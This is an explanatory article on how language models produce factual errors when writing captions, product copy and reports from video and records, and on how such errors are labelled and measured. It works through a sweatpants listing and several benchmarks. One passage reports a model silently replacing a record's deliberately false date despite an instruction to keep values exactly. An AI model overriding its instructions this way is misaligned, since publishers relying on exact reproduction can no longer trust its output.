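# Factual errors in text generated from video and structured data: measurement, causes and correction

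## How models write text from video and from records

Video-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from footage, and data-to-text generation does the same from a structured record, which stores facts in a table or as named fields and values. Each task once had its own software, but now a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, usually does both, sometimes in a single request. The prose is fluent but often contains statements that neither the footage nor the record supports.

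Models that write text from video and records are used for ordinary commercial and clerical work. Captions describe what happens in a clip, for search engines and for people who cannot watch it. Product copy turns a seller's video and specifications into persuasive text. Recaps condense an episode or a season for viewers who have forgotten it. Incident reports describe a collision or a break-in from camera footage. Sports and data reports turn box scores or tables of figures into paragraphs. For instance, the system in *EpiNarrate* (2026) writes narratives from projections of how an epidemic may develop.

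*Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that Amazon's Prime Video began testing AI-made video recaps in the United States in November 2025 and withdrew the one for the series Fallout in December, after viewers pointed out its mistakes. Gizmodo noted that the narration placed the show's flashbacks in the 1950s instead of 2077.

### A pair of sweatpants

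A product listing makes a handier specimen than a television season, since it is small and holds a video and a record side by side. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Attract me to Buy*, print one as the opening illustration of E-MMAD, their dataset of product videos and advertising text from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The product is a pair of men's sweatpants. The listing has a video of them, a one-line summary of their main features (thin, cotton, relaxed, tapered) and a list of attributes:

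- Brand: Adidas
- Material: Pure cotton
- Crowd object: Youth men

"Crowd object" is a machine translation from Chinese and means the intended buyer. Four sentences of advertising copy follow the list. The copy promises a "pretty comfy and breathable skin feel", mentions the three stripes and the side pockets, describes the style as retro college, and calls plain sweatpants a wardrobe necessity.

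### From footage to words

Suppose the sweatpants video runs for 30 seconds, about the average in E-MMAD, at 30 frames a second, which gives 900 frames. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, a step called frame sampling, so 30 frames go in and the software drops the other 870. A half-second close-up of the washing label can fall between two samples, and Google warns that rapid motion and quick scene changes may lose detail at this rate. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that no encoder can recover an event from a frame that was not sampled.

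Models often sample long videos more sparsely than short ones. The model in *Penguin-VL* (2026) takes frames at a fixed rate until the video is long enough to reach a maximum number of frames. For longer videos, it spreads that maximum evenly over the whole length. If the maximum were 180, for example, a three-minute clip would get one frame a second and an hour of footage would get one every twenty seconds. Some newer systems are more selective. In what Google calls agentic mode, the model picks stretches of the timeline to load and adjusts the frame rate as it goes. On long videos, this uses up to 88% fewer tokens (the units of input, explained below) and gives somewhat better results, though the model still gets no information from footage it does not load.

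Next comes encoding. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each frame into vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for the contents of the picture. A smaller network called the connector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Wu and colleagues write the two steps in one line, here with slightly simpler symbols:

z₁, …, z_L = P(E(x₁, …, x_T))

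The x's are the sampled frames, E is the encoder, P is the connector, and the z's are the L vectors that the language model receives. Engineers call these vectors video tokens, by analogy with text tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model splits text into.

The smaller L is, the more detail is lost. Google allots 258 tokens to a frame at high resolution and 66 at low, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound, so the sweatpants clip takes roughly 9,000 tokens at high resolution and 3,000 at low. At the low setting, 66 vectors must represent the stripes, the pockets, the weave of the cloth and the room behind the person wearing the sweatpants. Other designs compress video further. *TimeLens* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open video model, merges every two consecutive frames during encoding, and Wu and colleagues cite a system that reduces a frame to as few as two tokens.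 The first details lost are small objects, which for a seller may well include the logo, and brief events.

When the number of tokens is fixed, including more frames of a video means lowering the resolution of each. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compares three ways of dividing about 5,760 tokens: 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half scale, or 256 at quarter scale. Halving a frame's height and width quarters its tokens, so each frame gets 360 tokens at full resolution and about 22 at quarter scale. Many small frames were the better default for long videos, but tasks that depend on fine detail did better with fewer, sharper ones. A single piece of product copy can need both high resolution, to read the brand off a waistband, and frames from the right half-second, to tell whether the pocket has a working zip.

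The video tokens then join the instruction ("write advertising copy for this product") and any record the developer supplies in one long sequence. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design in which each frame's tokens follow a timestamp in ordinary text, so the model receives something like a series of dated photographs. The sequence and the finished text must together fit within a maximum length, called the context window.

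Now the model writes. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the chosen token joins the context for the next step. If c stands for everything in the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole text is

p(y₁, …, y_N | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}, c)

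Suppose the text so far is "These sweatpants from". The model might give "Adidas" a probability of 0.85 and "Nike" 0.06 (invented numbers). These probabilities depend on the prompt, which contains the frames and perhaps the brand field, and on the language prior, the expectation of what usually comes next in text of this kind regardless of the source. The formula gives one probability per token, which doesn't show how much the footage contributed. Zhang and colleagues describe a resulting error in which the model writes "Nike" for an Adidas shoe because a similar Nike shoe appeared in its training data. The error can also spread, because every word after "Nike" depends on it, and the model becomes more likely to mention a swoosh than three stripes.

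### From fields to words

Programs wrote text from records long before language models could. The classical systems, which *EpiNarrate* reviews briefly, worked in stages that engineers designed by hand: select the facts, plan the sentences, put them into words. Such a system writes "Adidas" because a rule copies the brand field into a slot. Neural networks trained on pairs of records and texts later replaced the stages, and developers now often just flatten the record into the prompt, as Markdown or as comma-separated values. The sweatpants record becomes a line of text:

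Brand: Adidas | Material: Pure cotton | Crowd object: Youth men

Another common format is the triple, which writes each fact as a subject, predicate and object, such as "sweatpants | brand | Adidas". With either format, a tokenizer splits the line into tokens that enter the model's context, and the model generates text the same way it does for video.

A record gives the model a word such as "Adidas" without the blurring a video encoder can cause, but information can be lost in other ways. A developer may pass along only some of the fields, or the software may cut off a long table at a length limit. The missing fields are then as unavailable to the model as unsampled video frames. If a record for sweatpants is cut off just after the brand, the product copy will still mention a fabric, which the model can easily supply from its language prior. Flattening a table into text also weakens the link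 between a value and its label. In a wide table, the column heading may come hundreds of tokens before the figure it explains, and the model can attach a correct number to the wrong thing.

Models nearly always write accurate text from short records. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models write sentences from sets of one to nine triples. Another language model graded how well each text matched its triples, and the two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96 out of 5. Scores generally fell as the number of triples rose, so these results are a poor guide to accuracy on much longer records, such as a season of basketball statistics.

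### Supported, contradicted, unsupported

The source is the material a model is given to write from, which may be a video, a record or both. A claim is the smallest piece of a text that can be true or false by itself, so "Adidas pants in pure cotton" contains two claims. A claim is supported if the source shows it, contradicted if the source shows otherwise, and unsupported if the source does neither.

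Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives sufficient evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts it. Finding that R ⊨ c does not hold is weaker than finding that R ⊨ ¬c holds, because R may contradict the claim or may not address it. The separate label "unsupported" is best kept for claims where neither relation holds.

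A hallucination is a contradicted or unsupported claim presented as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's entry into the field to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. It was later applied to summaries that add things their document does not contain, and now often means any fluent falsehood. Definitions still differ, so two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may have counted different things. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to the chosen source, and would label a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines video hallucination as plausible text that contradicts the footage, but its classification also includes claims with no visual evidence.

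Faithfulness is agreement with the source. Factuality is agreement with the world. The sweatpants listing shows how the two come apart:

| Claim | Against the listing | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| The brand is Adidas | supported | true |
| The brand is Nike | contradicted | false |
| Adidas is a German company | unsupported | true |
| The fabric keeps its shape after fifty washes | unsupported | nobody knows |

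Text can also be faithful to its source record but false, as when a product description repeats a seller's entry of "pure cotton" for a polyester blend.

The standard example of a true but unfaithful statement comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it does not give the year of the election. One model's summary and a summary written by a BBC journalist both gave the year as 2016. This is correct, but a reader could not have learned it from the article alone. Correct additions like this were rare in the systems of the time. When Maynez and colleagues had people check the added material, more than 90% of it was wrong.

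Kochelka and colleagues deliberately put false values into records. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The model Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date, although it was instructed to keep every value exactly. This is a problem for anyone who has to publish what is in a database, because a model that silently corrects one entry may also silently change another that was right.

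Opinions differ on how much added information to allow. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledges that they can help. For the sweatpants, it is probably sensible to allow background ("a German company") but not additions about the goods themselves, because a buyer will hold the seller to that wording.

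An omission is something important in the source that the text leaves out. Omissions are hard to detect because they don't make any sentence in the text wrong, so a checker has to start from the source and look for what is missing. Not every absent field is an omission. The listings in E-MMAD contain 21 attribute words on average, and about six of them appear in the copy. Leaving the season out of the sweatpants copy hardly matters, but leaving out "men" might lead customers to return them.

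### A caption and an advertisement

A plain caption of the sweatpants video might read "A man in striped sweatpants turns in front of the camera." Zhang and colleagues count an average of eight or nine words per caption in two widely used datasets, compared with 97 for the English advertising copy in E-MMAD. The sweatpants caption contains perhaps three claims, which a person with the video open could check in seconds.

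The advertisement for the same trousers makes about a dozen claims. If each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a text with three claims would contain an error 14% of the time and a text with twelve 46% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and this comparison understates the advertisement's risk of error because its claims are harder to support. The brand and the cotton come from the record, and a camera can show the stripes and pockets. But no frame can show that the trousers are "breathable", and no field contains the word. Advertisements for cotton clothing tend to mention it. The seller wrote the copy on that listing, and a model trained to imitate it learns to write "breathable" too.

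## Deciding whether a statement is supported by the source

Two careful people can check the same advertisement against the same listing and count different numbers of errors. One counts "breathable" as an error because the listing doesn't support it, while the other accepts it as ordinary sales talk. Both have read the listing correctly but are following different rules. A team has to agree on those rules before it compares two systems or decides whether a text is fit to publish.

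### Labelling a text claim by claim

The first step is to split the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. A labeller, either a person or a language model (called a judge model), then decides whether the source supports each claim.

Some researchers split the text less finely. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025), a test of video captions, judges whole sentences. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), another video test, judges events, each made up of an action and its participants. The choice of unit can greatly affect the error rate. If one of the four claims in a sentence is wrong, the error rate is 25% by claims and 100% by sentences.

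Next, the labeller looks for evidence and notes its location, using a field name for the record or a time for the video. The judge model in *ARGUS* has to quote a line of evidence, or leave the space empty, before it gives a verdict. This makes it harder to approve a claim just because it sounds right. The evidence should come from the source itself. Rawal and colleagues use a human caption in place of the video, and they acknowledge in the appendix to *ARGUS* that if the caption omits a flower in the background, the judge may count the flower as a hallucination even though it is plainly visible in the video.

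Confirming that a video contains no evidence for a claim takes longer than finding some, because the labeller has to watch the whole video. Whether the lack of evidence contradicts the claim depends on what the claim is about. A clip with no jogging contradicts "The model jogs in this clip", which describes the clip itself. The same clip neither supports nor contradicts "These trousers are good for jogging", because that claim is about the trousers in general.

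After gathering the evidence, the labeller chooses one of the three labels. If a caption says a woman is cooking but the video shows a man cooking, the claim is contradicted. If the shot is so blurred that it shows only that somebody is cooking, "woman" is unsupported.

The last step is to record the type of error, because two models with the same error rate may need different repairs. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, sorted 30 table descriptions from each of several models by error type. Twelve of those from GPT-2, a small, old model, went off topic or repeated parts of the prompt. Twelve from a fine-tuned version of LLaDA, a newer model, stayed on topic but swapped one name or value for another. Comparing the text with the table's fields would catch many of these swaps, but a model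 that doesn't use its table probably needs replacing.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Much of the research on hallucination uses a distinction that Maynez and colleagues introduced in their study of news summaries. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. In one model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, Sadiq Khan is a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but never says that he had held it. In another model's summary, Goldsmith is called "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error because that name does not appear in the article.

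Later papers often define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" by whether a statement contradicts the source instead. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document about an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 is intrinsic because it contradicts the document, and adding a flood is extrinsic because nobody can verify it from the document. Merimi and colleagues use the terms this way too.

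The two definitions often give different answers. "Nigel" contradicts an article that calls the man Zac, yet Maynez and colleagues class it as extrinsic. "Nike" in copy for the Adidas sweatpants would likewise be extrinsic by the original definition and intrinsic by the later one. Anyone comparing published intrinsic rates has to check which definition each study used. For labelling, "contradicted" and "unsupported" are clearer. The original division is more useful for diagnosis, since Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from processing the document badly and extrinsic ones from generating text that depends too little on it.

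They also had three annotators check summaries of 500 articles, and counted an error only where all three marked the same word. Between 17% and 20% of each model's summaries contained an intrinsic error, and between 63% and 72% an extrinsic one. For summaries written by BBC journalists, the figures were 7% and 73%. The journalists added outside material at least as often as the models did, but misrepresented the article's content much less often.

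Researchers have since applied this division to video. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses VideoHallucer for evaluation, a set of yes-or-no questions with separate categories for factual and non-factual extrinsic errors.

### Distortion and fabrication in video

Many video errors concern when something happened or who was involved. The survey by Huang and colleagues sorts them by whether the video contains visual evidence for what the text describes. If the evidence is there but the text gets the timing or identities wrong, the error is called dynamic distortion. This includes putting events in the wrong order, misjudging how long an action lasts, miscounting repetitions, and treating two people as one. If there is no clear visual evidence, the error is called content fabrication. The model may have added an action that usually goes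 with an object or setting, such as cooking in a kitchen, or relied on the soundtrack when the pictures show something else.

The survey's borderline case is the sentence "The person is standing up." This is dynamic distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, because the model has reversed a real movement, but it is content fabrication if the video shows no movement between sitting and standing.

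This test identifies the type of error but not whether the label should be "contradicted" or "unsupported". If a description says that someone stands up, the video contradicts it when the person stays seated in full view, but the statement is only unsupported when the person is out of shot. Both errors are fabrications, so a labeller should record the type and the label separately.

The scheme has gaps when applied to product copy. Huang and colleagues deliberately limit it to errors peculiar to video, so it has no natural category for a wrong brand or colour. They also treat visual evidence as decisive, and count an emotion inferred from tone of voice instead of facial expression as fabrication. That makes sense when the text describes only the pictures. But if the source includes a voice-over, and the presenter says that the trousers come in three colours, the claim is supported even if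 the camera shows only one.

### Inference, opinion and sales language

No source states everything that follows from it, so some inference has to count as support. Maynez and colleagues count paraphrases and anything that a reader can infer from the document as supported. ARGUS gives its judge more detailed instructions. The judge should accept "a large airplane" when the human caption says only "airplane", because most airplanes are large and the caption's writer would have mentioned an unusually small one. It should also accept a statement that the lighting stayed the same if the caption mentions no change. More specific details count as undetermined, the ARGUS term for claims that the evidence does not settle.

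The threshold for counting a statement as supported should probably be higher for product copy. Most sweatpants have an elastic waist, but some buyers want a drawstring and will rely on the copy. A statement about the type of waist should count as unsupported unless the video or the record confirms it.

World knowledge causes a similar difficulty. A labeller needs some of it to understand the source, for instance to recognise three stripes as the Adidas mark. This differs from using knowledge to add a fact that is not in the source, such as the correct year in the summaries of the Goldsmith article.

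The simplest treatment is to label such a claim unsupported and record in a second column whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues did much the same in two rounds, first checking the summaries against the articles and then letting annotators look up those that failed on Wikipedia or Google. An editor can then allow true background without labelling it as supported by the source. The second column needs a date because facts change. "President Obama", for example, stopped being correct in January 2017.

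Statements about mood and motive are harder to check because there is often nothing to look up. Rawal and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the stronger models they tested, made slightly more errors in summary sentences than some weaker ones because their summaries included interpretations of motives, atmosphere and mood. A workable rule is to accept what a camera can record and mark the rest unsupported unless someone in the source says it. Under this rule, "She smiles at the boy" can be supported by the footage alone, while "She is proud of him" cannot. The rule matters most in incident reports, where "the driver accelerated as the light changed" is an observation and "the driver was trying to beat the light" is close to an accusation.

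Sales language mixes opinions with factual claims. The sweatpants copy calls the trousers "comfy" and "pure cotton". "Pure cotton" is a claim because a laboratory could show that it is false. No test could disprove "comfy" for every wearer, so it is an opinion and a labeller can leave it out of the count. "Breathable" is a claim, although it sounds like an opinion, because a laboratory can measure how much air passes through a cloth.

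Zhang and colleagues seem to make a similar distinction. In their example, they underline the words that matter for faithfulness, including "Adidas pants", "pure cotton" and "three-stripe", but not "comfy" or "breathable". Leaving "breathable" unmarked is reasonable for checking copy against a list of attributes, but riskier for deciding what a shop can promise. Superlatives also need care, because "the softest sweatpants we have ever made" is a comparison that could be false.

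Text shown in a video is part of the source, and in a commercial it may be the only place where a price or a cooking time appears. One human caption in ARGUS describes a pasta advertisement in which a recipe card gives the time as 8 minutes. If a model reported 10 minutes, the ARGUS judge should mark a contradiction. Lee and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore all mentions of visible text, so the same mistake would not count as an error in NOAH.

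On-screen text sometimes conflicts with the record. A close-up of the washing label might show "95% cotton" while the material field contains "Pure cotton". The team needs a rule for which source to trust, and here the best rule is probably to stop and ask the seller.

### Whether unsettled claims count as errors

Researchers disagree most about undetermined claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. ARGUS penalizes an undetermined sentence as heavily as a contradicted one. About two-thirds of the errors Rawal and colleagues found were undetermined, so leaving those out would cut an error rate of 45% to about 15%. The undetermined share was also larger for better models. Counting only contradictions would therefore make the models look more accurate and exaggerate how quickly they were improving.

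The strict rule suits specifications, incident reports and other texts whose readers rely on each statement. It works best when the labeller can see the whole source. If the labeller checks statements against a human-written caption instead of the video, some of those marked as errors will be correct details that the caption left out.

*Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes a more lenient approach in training its captioning model, MVRCap. A judge compares each caption with a reference text and looks for contradictions, so it accepts valid paraphrases, but it also penalises invented objects. This leniency makes sense in training because the reference is incomplete, and a strict judge would penalise correct details that the reference omits. However, the model may learn to add details that nobody can check. MVRCap's training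 captions also cover mood and atmosphere, which the ARGUS judge might well mark as undetermined.

NOAH has narrower rules because Lee and colleagues designed it to test whether models invent events to make a story coherent. Their judge ignores on-screen text, emotional descriptions, reasonable visual inferences and minor attributes such as colour and clothing, unless an attribute contradicts the annotated events. It counts new actions, new participants and contradictions as errors. These rules keep small descriptive differences from dominating the result, but they would miss most of the possible errors in product copy, where attributes matter most.

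A team building its own system is safest storing all three labels and reporting contradicted and unsupported claims separately. Readers can then calculate the lenient rate, which they could not do if the labeller had recorded only "error" or "no error".

### The sweatpants copy with mistakes in it

Here is an invented, flawed version of the copy:

> These Nike sweatpants are pure cotton, made in Germany and right for spring. Three stripes run down each leg, and the side pockets close with a zip. The comfy, breathable fabric dries in an hour. They are cut for young men, and in our clip the model jogs in them.

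The source is the original listing, including its summary line, which describes the trousers as "spring autumn" wear. Suppose the video shows only a man turning slowly with his hands over the pocket openings.

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brand is Nike | Record: Adidas | contradicted | swapped name |
| The material is pure cotton | Record: Pure cotton | supported | |
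| They are made in Germany | None | unsupported | added fact |
| They suit spring | Summary: spring autumn | supported | |
| Three stripes run down each leg | Video | supported | |
| The side pockets close with a zip | None: hands cover the openings | unsupported | added detail |
| The fabric is breathable | None | unsupported | added property |
| The fabric dries in an hour | None | unsupported | added property |
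| They are for young men | Record: Youth men | supported | |
| The model jogs in the clip | Video: he only turns | contradicted | content fabrication |

"Comfy" is an opinion, so it is not in the table. Of the ten claims, four are supported, two are contradicted and four are unsupported:

contradicted share = 2 / 10 = 20%

unsupported share = 4 / 10 = 40%

The error rate is 60% under the strict rule and 20% under a rule that counts only contradictions. If a labeller treated "comfy" as an unsupported claim, there would be eleven claims, 45% of them unsupported. Judging whole sentences, as in ARGUS, would give a strict error rate of 100%, because each of the four sentences contains at least one mistake. Under NOAH's rules, the jog is probably the only event in the text, so a judge might never consider the drying time or the country of manufacture.

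## Measuring how often video descriptions are wrong

To estimate how often a system makes mistakes, people have to label many of its texts by the same rules and calculate an error rate from the labels. Published error rates for video captions range from about 15% to 98%, and differences in how studies count errors probably explain as much of that range as differences between models.

### A hand count from 2023

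In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) made the first thorough count of factual errors in video descriptions. They randomly chose 200 videos from ActivityNet Captions, a collection of clips of everyday activities, and 100 from YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos. Five captioning systems wrote a paragraph about each video, though some of the systems differed between the two collections. This produced 1,500 paragraphs containing 6,552 sentences. The systems were specialised captioning networks, much weaker than today's video language models.

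Three graduate students scored every paragraph from 1 to 5, marked each sentence as right or wrong, and then marked the wrong words. The majority label became the final one for sentences and words. The students counted anything that contradicted the video or did not appear in it as an error, but they ignored omissions.

Errors appeared in 57.0% of the sentences, 87.8% of the paragraphs and 15.2% of the words in the same set of captions. The paragraph figure depends heavily on paragraph length. The cooking paragraphs averaged nearly seven sentences, and 98% of them contained an error, compared with 82.7% of the activity paragraphs, which averaged about three sentences.

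Liu and Wan then sorted the errors by type, using only words and phrases that the students had marked at least twice. In the activity videos, 38.3% of these errors concerned actions, 25.6% people (such as "a woman" for "a man") and 19.6% objects. Another 6.6% were wrong adjectives, such as colours and numbers. In the cooking videos, objects made up 92.7%, so the most common mistakes can differ greatly with the kind of video.

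To check whether the students agreed with each other, Liu and Wan used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the activity videos, alpha was 0.741 for paragraphs, 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for single words. The cooking videos scored somewhat higher, from 0.783 down to 0.688. Liu and Wan call this substantial agreement, but the three annotators often disagreed about which word was wrong, despite training and detailed written instructions.

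They also tested whether software could replace the students. The usual scores for captions, BLEU and CIDEr, measure how many words and short phrases a caption shares with a reference text, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. If the reference is "A man in striped sweatpants turns in front of the camera", a caption that wrongly says "woman" instead of "man" still shares ten of the eleven words. "Someone spins to show off his trousers" is true but shares none.

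On the activity videos, the correlation (1 is perfect) with the students' paragraph scores was 0.18 for BLEU-4, the version that counts phrases of up to four words, and 0.15 for CIDEr. On the cooking videos, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.15. These scores can also rank systems in the wrong order. MART scored 24.4 on CIDEr and PDVC-pred scored 19.3, but only 41% of MART's sentences were free of errors, against 51% of PDVC-pred's. Scores that compare the text with the video frames as well as the reference correlated more strongly, at about 0.5. Liu and Wan's measure, FactVC, had a higher correlation still. They built it by training an image-and-text model on captions in which they had swapped people, actions, objects and adjectives.

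Word-overlap scores are still unreliable, even though captions have improved. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had people accept or reject descriptions by six recent models, then checked whether BLEU-4 scores differed between the two groups. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected description, the accepted one had the higher score 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

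### How ARGUS calculates its score

Having several people watch every video is slow, so in ARGUS, Rawal and colleagues replaced most of that work with a comparison of texts. They collected 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, each with a detailed human caption. A judge model, GPT-4o, classes each sentence of a model's description as a summary, a visual description or an action, and checks the sentence against the caption. When the caption supports an action, the judge quotes the relevant line as evidence, and software uses that line to check whether the description puts events in the right order.

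The hallucination score divides the cost of a description's mistakes by a maximum cost. In slightly simpler notation than the original:

score = 100 × (f + 0.1 × v) / ((n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of sentences, f is the number that the judge did not find supported, d is the number of supported actions, and v is the number of pairs of supported actions in the wrong order. An unsupported sentence carries a penalty of 1 and a reversed pair carries a penalty of 0.1. If one action is out of order with more than ten others, treating it as false gives a lower penalty, and the software looks for the combination with the lowest total.

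Suppose a clip shows a man in a white room who puts his hands in his pockets and then turns to the left. A model writes:

> A man stands in a white room. He turns to the left. He puts his hands in his pockets. A dog walks past.

The first sentence is a supported description. The next two are supported actions in the wrong order. There is no dog. So n = 4, f = 1, d = 2 and v = 1:

score = 100 × (1 + 0.1) / ((4 − 2) + 0.1 × 1) = 100 × 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 52%

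Only one sentence in four is false. The reversed pair adds little, since the score would be 48% with the actions in the right order. Most of the gap comes from the denominator, which leaves out supported actions apart from the small allowance for their order. The result therefore depends on what the true sentences are about:

| The three supported sentences | Order of the actions | Calculation | Score |
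|---|---|---|---|
| Three descriptions | – | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| One description, two actions | right | 1 / 2.1 | 48% |
| One description, two actions | wrong | 1.1 / 2.1 | 52% |
| Three actions | right | 1 / 1.3 | 77% |
| Three actions | fully reversed | 1.3 / 1.3 | 100% |

Each of the five captions has four sentences, one of which is false. The ARGUS score is therefore not the share of false sentences, although Rawal and colleagues sometimes describe it as the percentage of hallucinated content. It also puts a model that correctly reports many actions at a disadvantage against one that mostly describes scenery. The ranking of models has some value, but a score of 41% does not mean that 41 sentences in a hundred are false.

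### What ARGUS found

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, giving each 16 frames per video unless it had its own sampling method. They ran the commercial models in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score, 41%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed at about 44%, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro had 48%. The best open model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, reached 45%. The worst, InternVL2 with 4 billion parameters, had 80%. Larger models hallucinated less in most families, but InternVL2 got worse as it grew from 1 to 4 billion parameters and only returned to its starting level at 8 billion.

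A model can avoid every false statement by writing nothing, so ARGUS also measures omission. It calculates omission the same way as hallucination, except that the judge checks whether the model's description supports each sentence of the human caption. Most models omitted more than they invented. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an omission score of around 60%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which was nearly as good as the commercial models on hallucination, had an omission score of 85%, which suggests that it avoided false statements partly by leaving things out. Overall, though, models that invented less also tended to omit less (a correlation of 0.65).

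Longer captions had slightly more hallucination (0.32) but were no more complete (0.09). Length may matter less with current models. Khedia and colleagues found no relation between the typical length of a model's captions and how often people had to correct them, and within each model the correlation was at most 0.14.

Giving models more frames reduced omissions but did not reliably reduce hallucination. Some improvement was to be expected, since sixteen frames from a 26-second clip leave gaps of more than a second and a half. When Rawal and colleagues raised the number of frames from 2 to 64 on a subset of 50 videos, all five models they tried omitted less. Hallucination fell by about 10% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% for the small model SmolVLM2, but it fluctuated for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL.

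To check the judge, twenty-six graduate students watched some of the clips and agreed with its verdict on 91.26% of the lines. They saw the verdict before giving their own opinion, which probably raised the figure. In about 8 of every 100 lines, the judge marked a hallucination where the student, who could see the video, found the line correct. In fewer than 1 in 100, the judge accepted a line that the student found wrong.

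Most of these false alarms concerned visual details missing from the human captions, which makes ARGUS scores somewhat too high. Some cases can't be settled without the video. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's description of the pasta advertisement includes several shots of a woman in a car, but the human caption mentions no car.

### Why yes/no tests are a poor guide to captions

Asking a model questions about a video takes less work than checking what it writes. VideoHallucer takes this approach, with questions grouped into several kinds of hallucination. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* says the test pairs a plain question with one that suggests something false, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. When Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample of the questions without the video, it got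 32.5% of the pairs right overall and 61.3% in one category, so some of a model's score on such a test can come from its language prior.

Answering even a fair question is a different task from writing a description. "Do the side pockets have a zip?" directs the model to the pockets and offers it two answers. A model writing copy has to decide whether to mention the pockets, and once it has written "The side pockets close with", it is committed to naming a fastening. Questions also cover only the mistakes the question writer thought of. Nobody would ask whether the fabric dries in an hour unless a model had already claimed it did.

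Rawal and colleagues give an example in which the model LLaVA-OneVision correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, but described two when asked for a caption. They also turned the sentences of models' own captions into true-or-false questions and had the same models answer them with the video available. Over 50 videos, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and the hallucination score of the captions was −0.48. Models that answered more accurately tended to hallucinate less in their captions, but accuracy on the questions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in hallucination scores (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

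Multiple-choice tests can also be a poor guide to how well a model describes video. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on both questions and captions. GPT-5 averaged 73.1 on questions about short videos and the cheaper GPT-5 mini averaged 66.8, but on captions GPT-5 mini scored 56.6 and GPT-5 scored 50.1. PLM-8B, an open model, scored 68.5 on the questions, ahead of GPT-5 mini, but only 10.9 on captions.

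Yes/no tests and tests of descriptions sometimes rank the same model first. In *No Place to Hide* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro led a group of recent commercial and open models on both, while GPT-5.4 led on multiple choice. A yes/no test may be enough to rule out a very poor model, but it can't measure the error rate of the text that a team will publish.

Some benchmarks combine two-way questions and free descriptions in one score, which can hide frequent errors in the descriptions. EventHallusion, a test built around misleading questions and unusual events, reports an overall score across 409 two-way questions and 302 free descriptions. A model that got 90% of the questions and 50% of the descriptions right would score 73%. *VidOmni-Bench* (2026) comes closer to real captions by having models label each sentence of a long caption as faithful or hallucinated. This still tests how well models check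 captions rather than how accurately they write them.

### Error rates in 2026

The most useful recent figures come from Khedia and colleagues at the data company Deccan AI. Six models described 196 video clips with a median length of ten seconds and the sound removed. Each model wrote an overview of the whole clip, typically 64 to 95 words, and a timeline that split it into about four time windows. Annotators then corrected the text instead of grading it. They left accurate wording alone, fixed every material mistake and recorded its type.

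| Model | Overviews needing correction | Captions with a factual error | Captions with an important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.3% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 27.9% | 36.4% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 30.2% | 32.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.9% | 46.4% | 19.3% |

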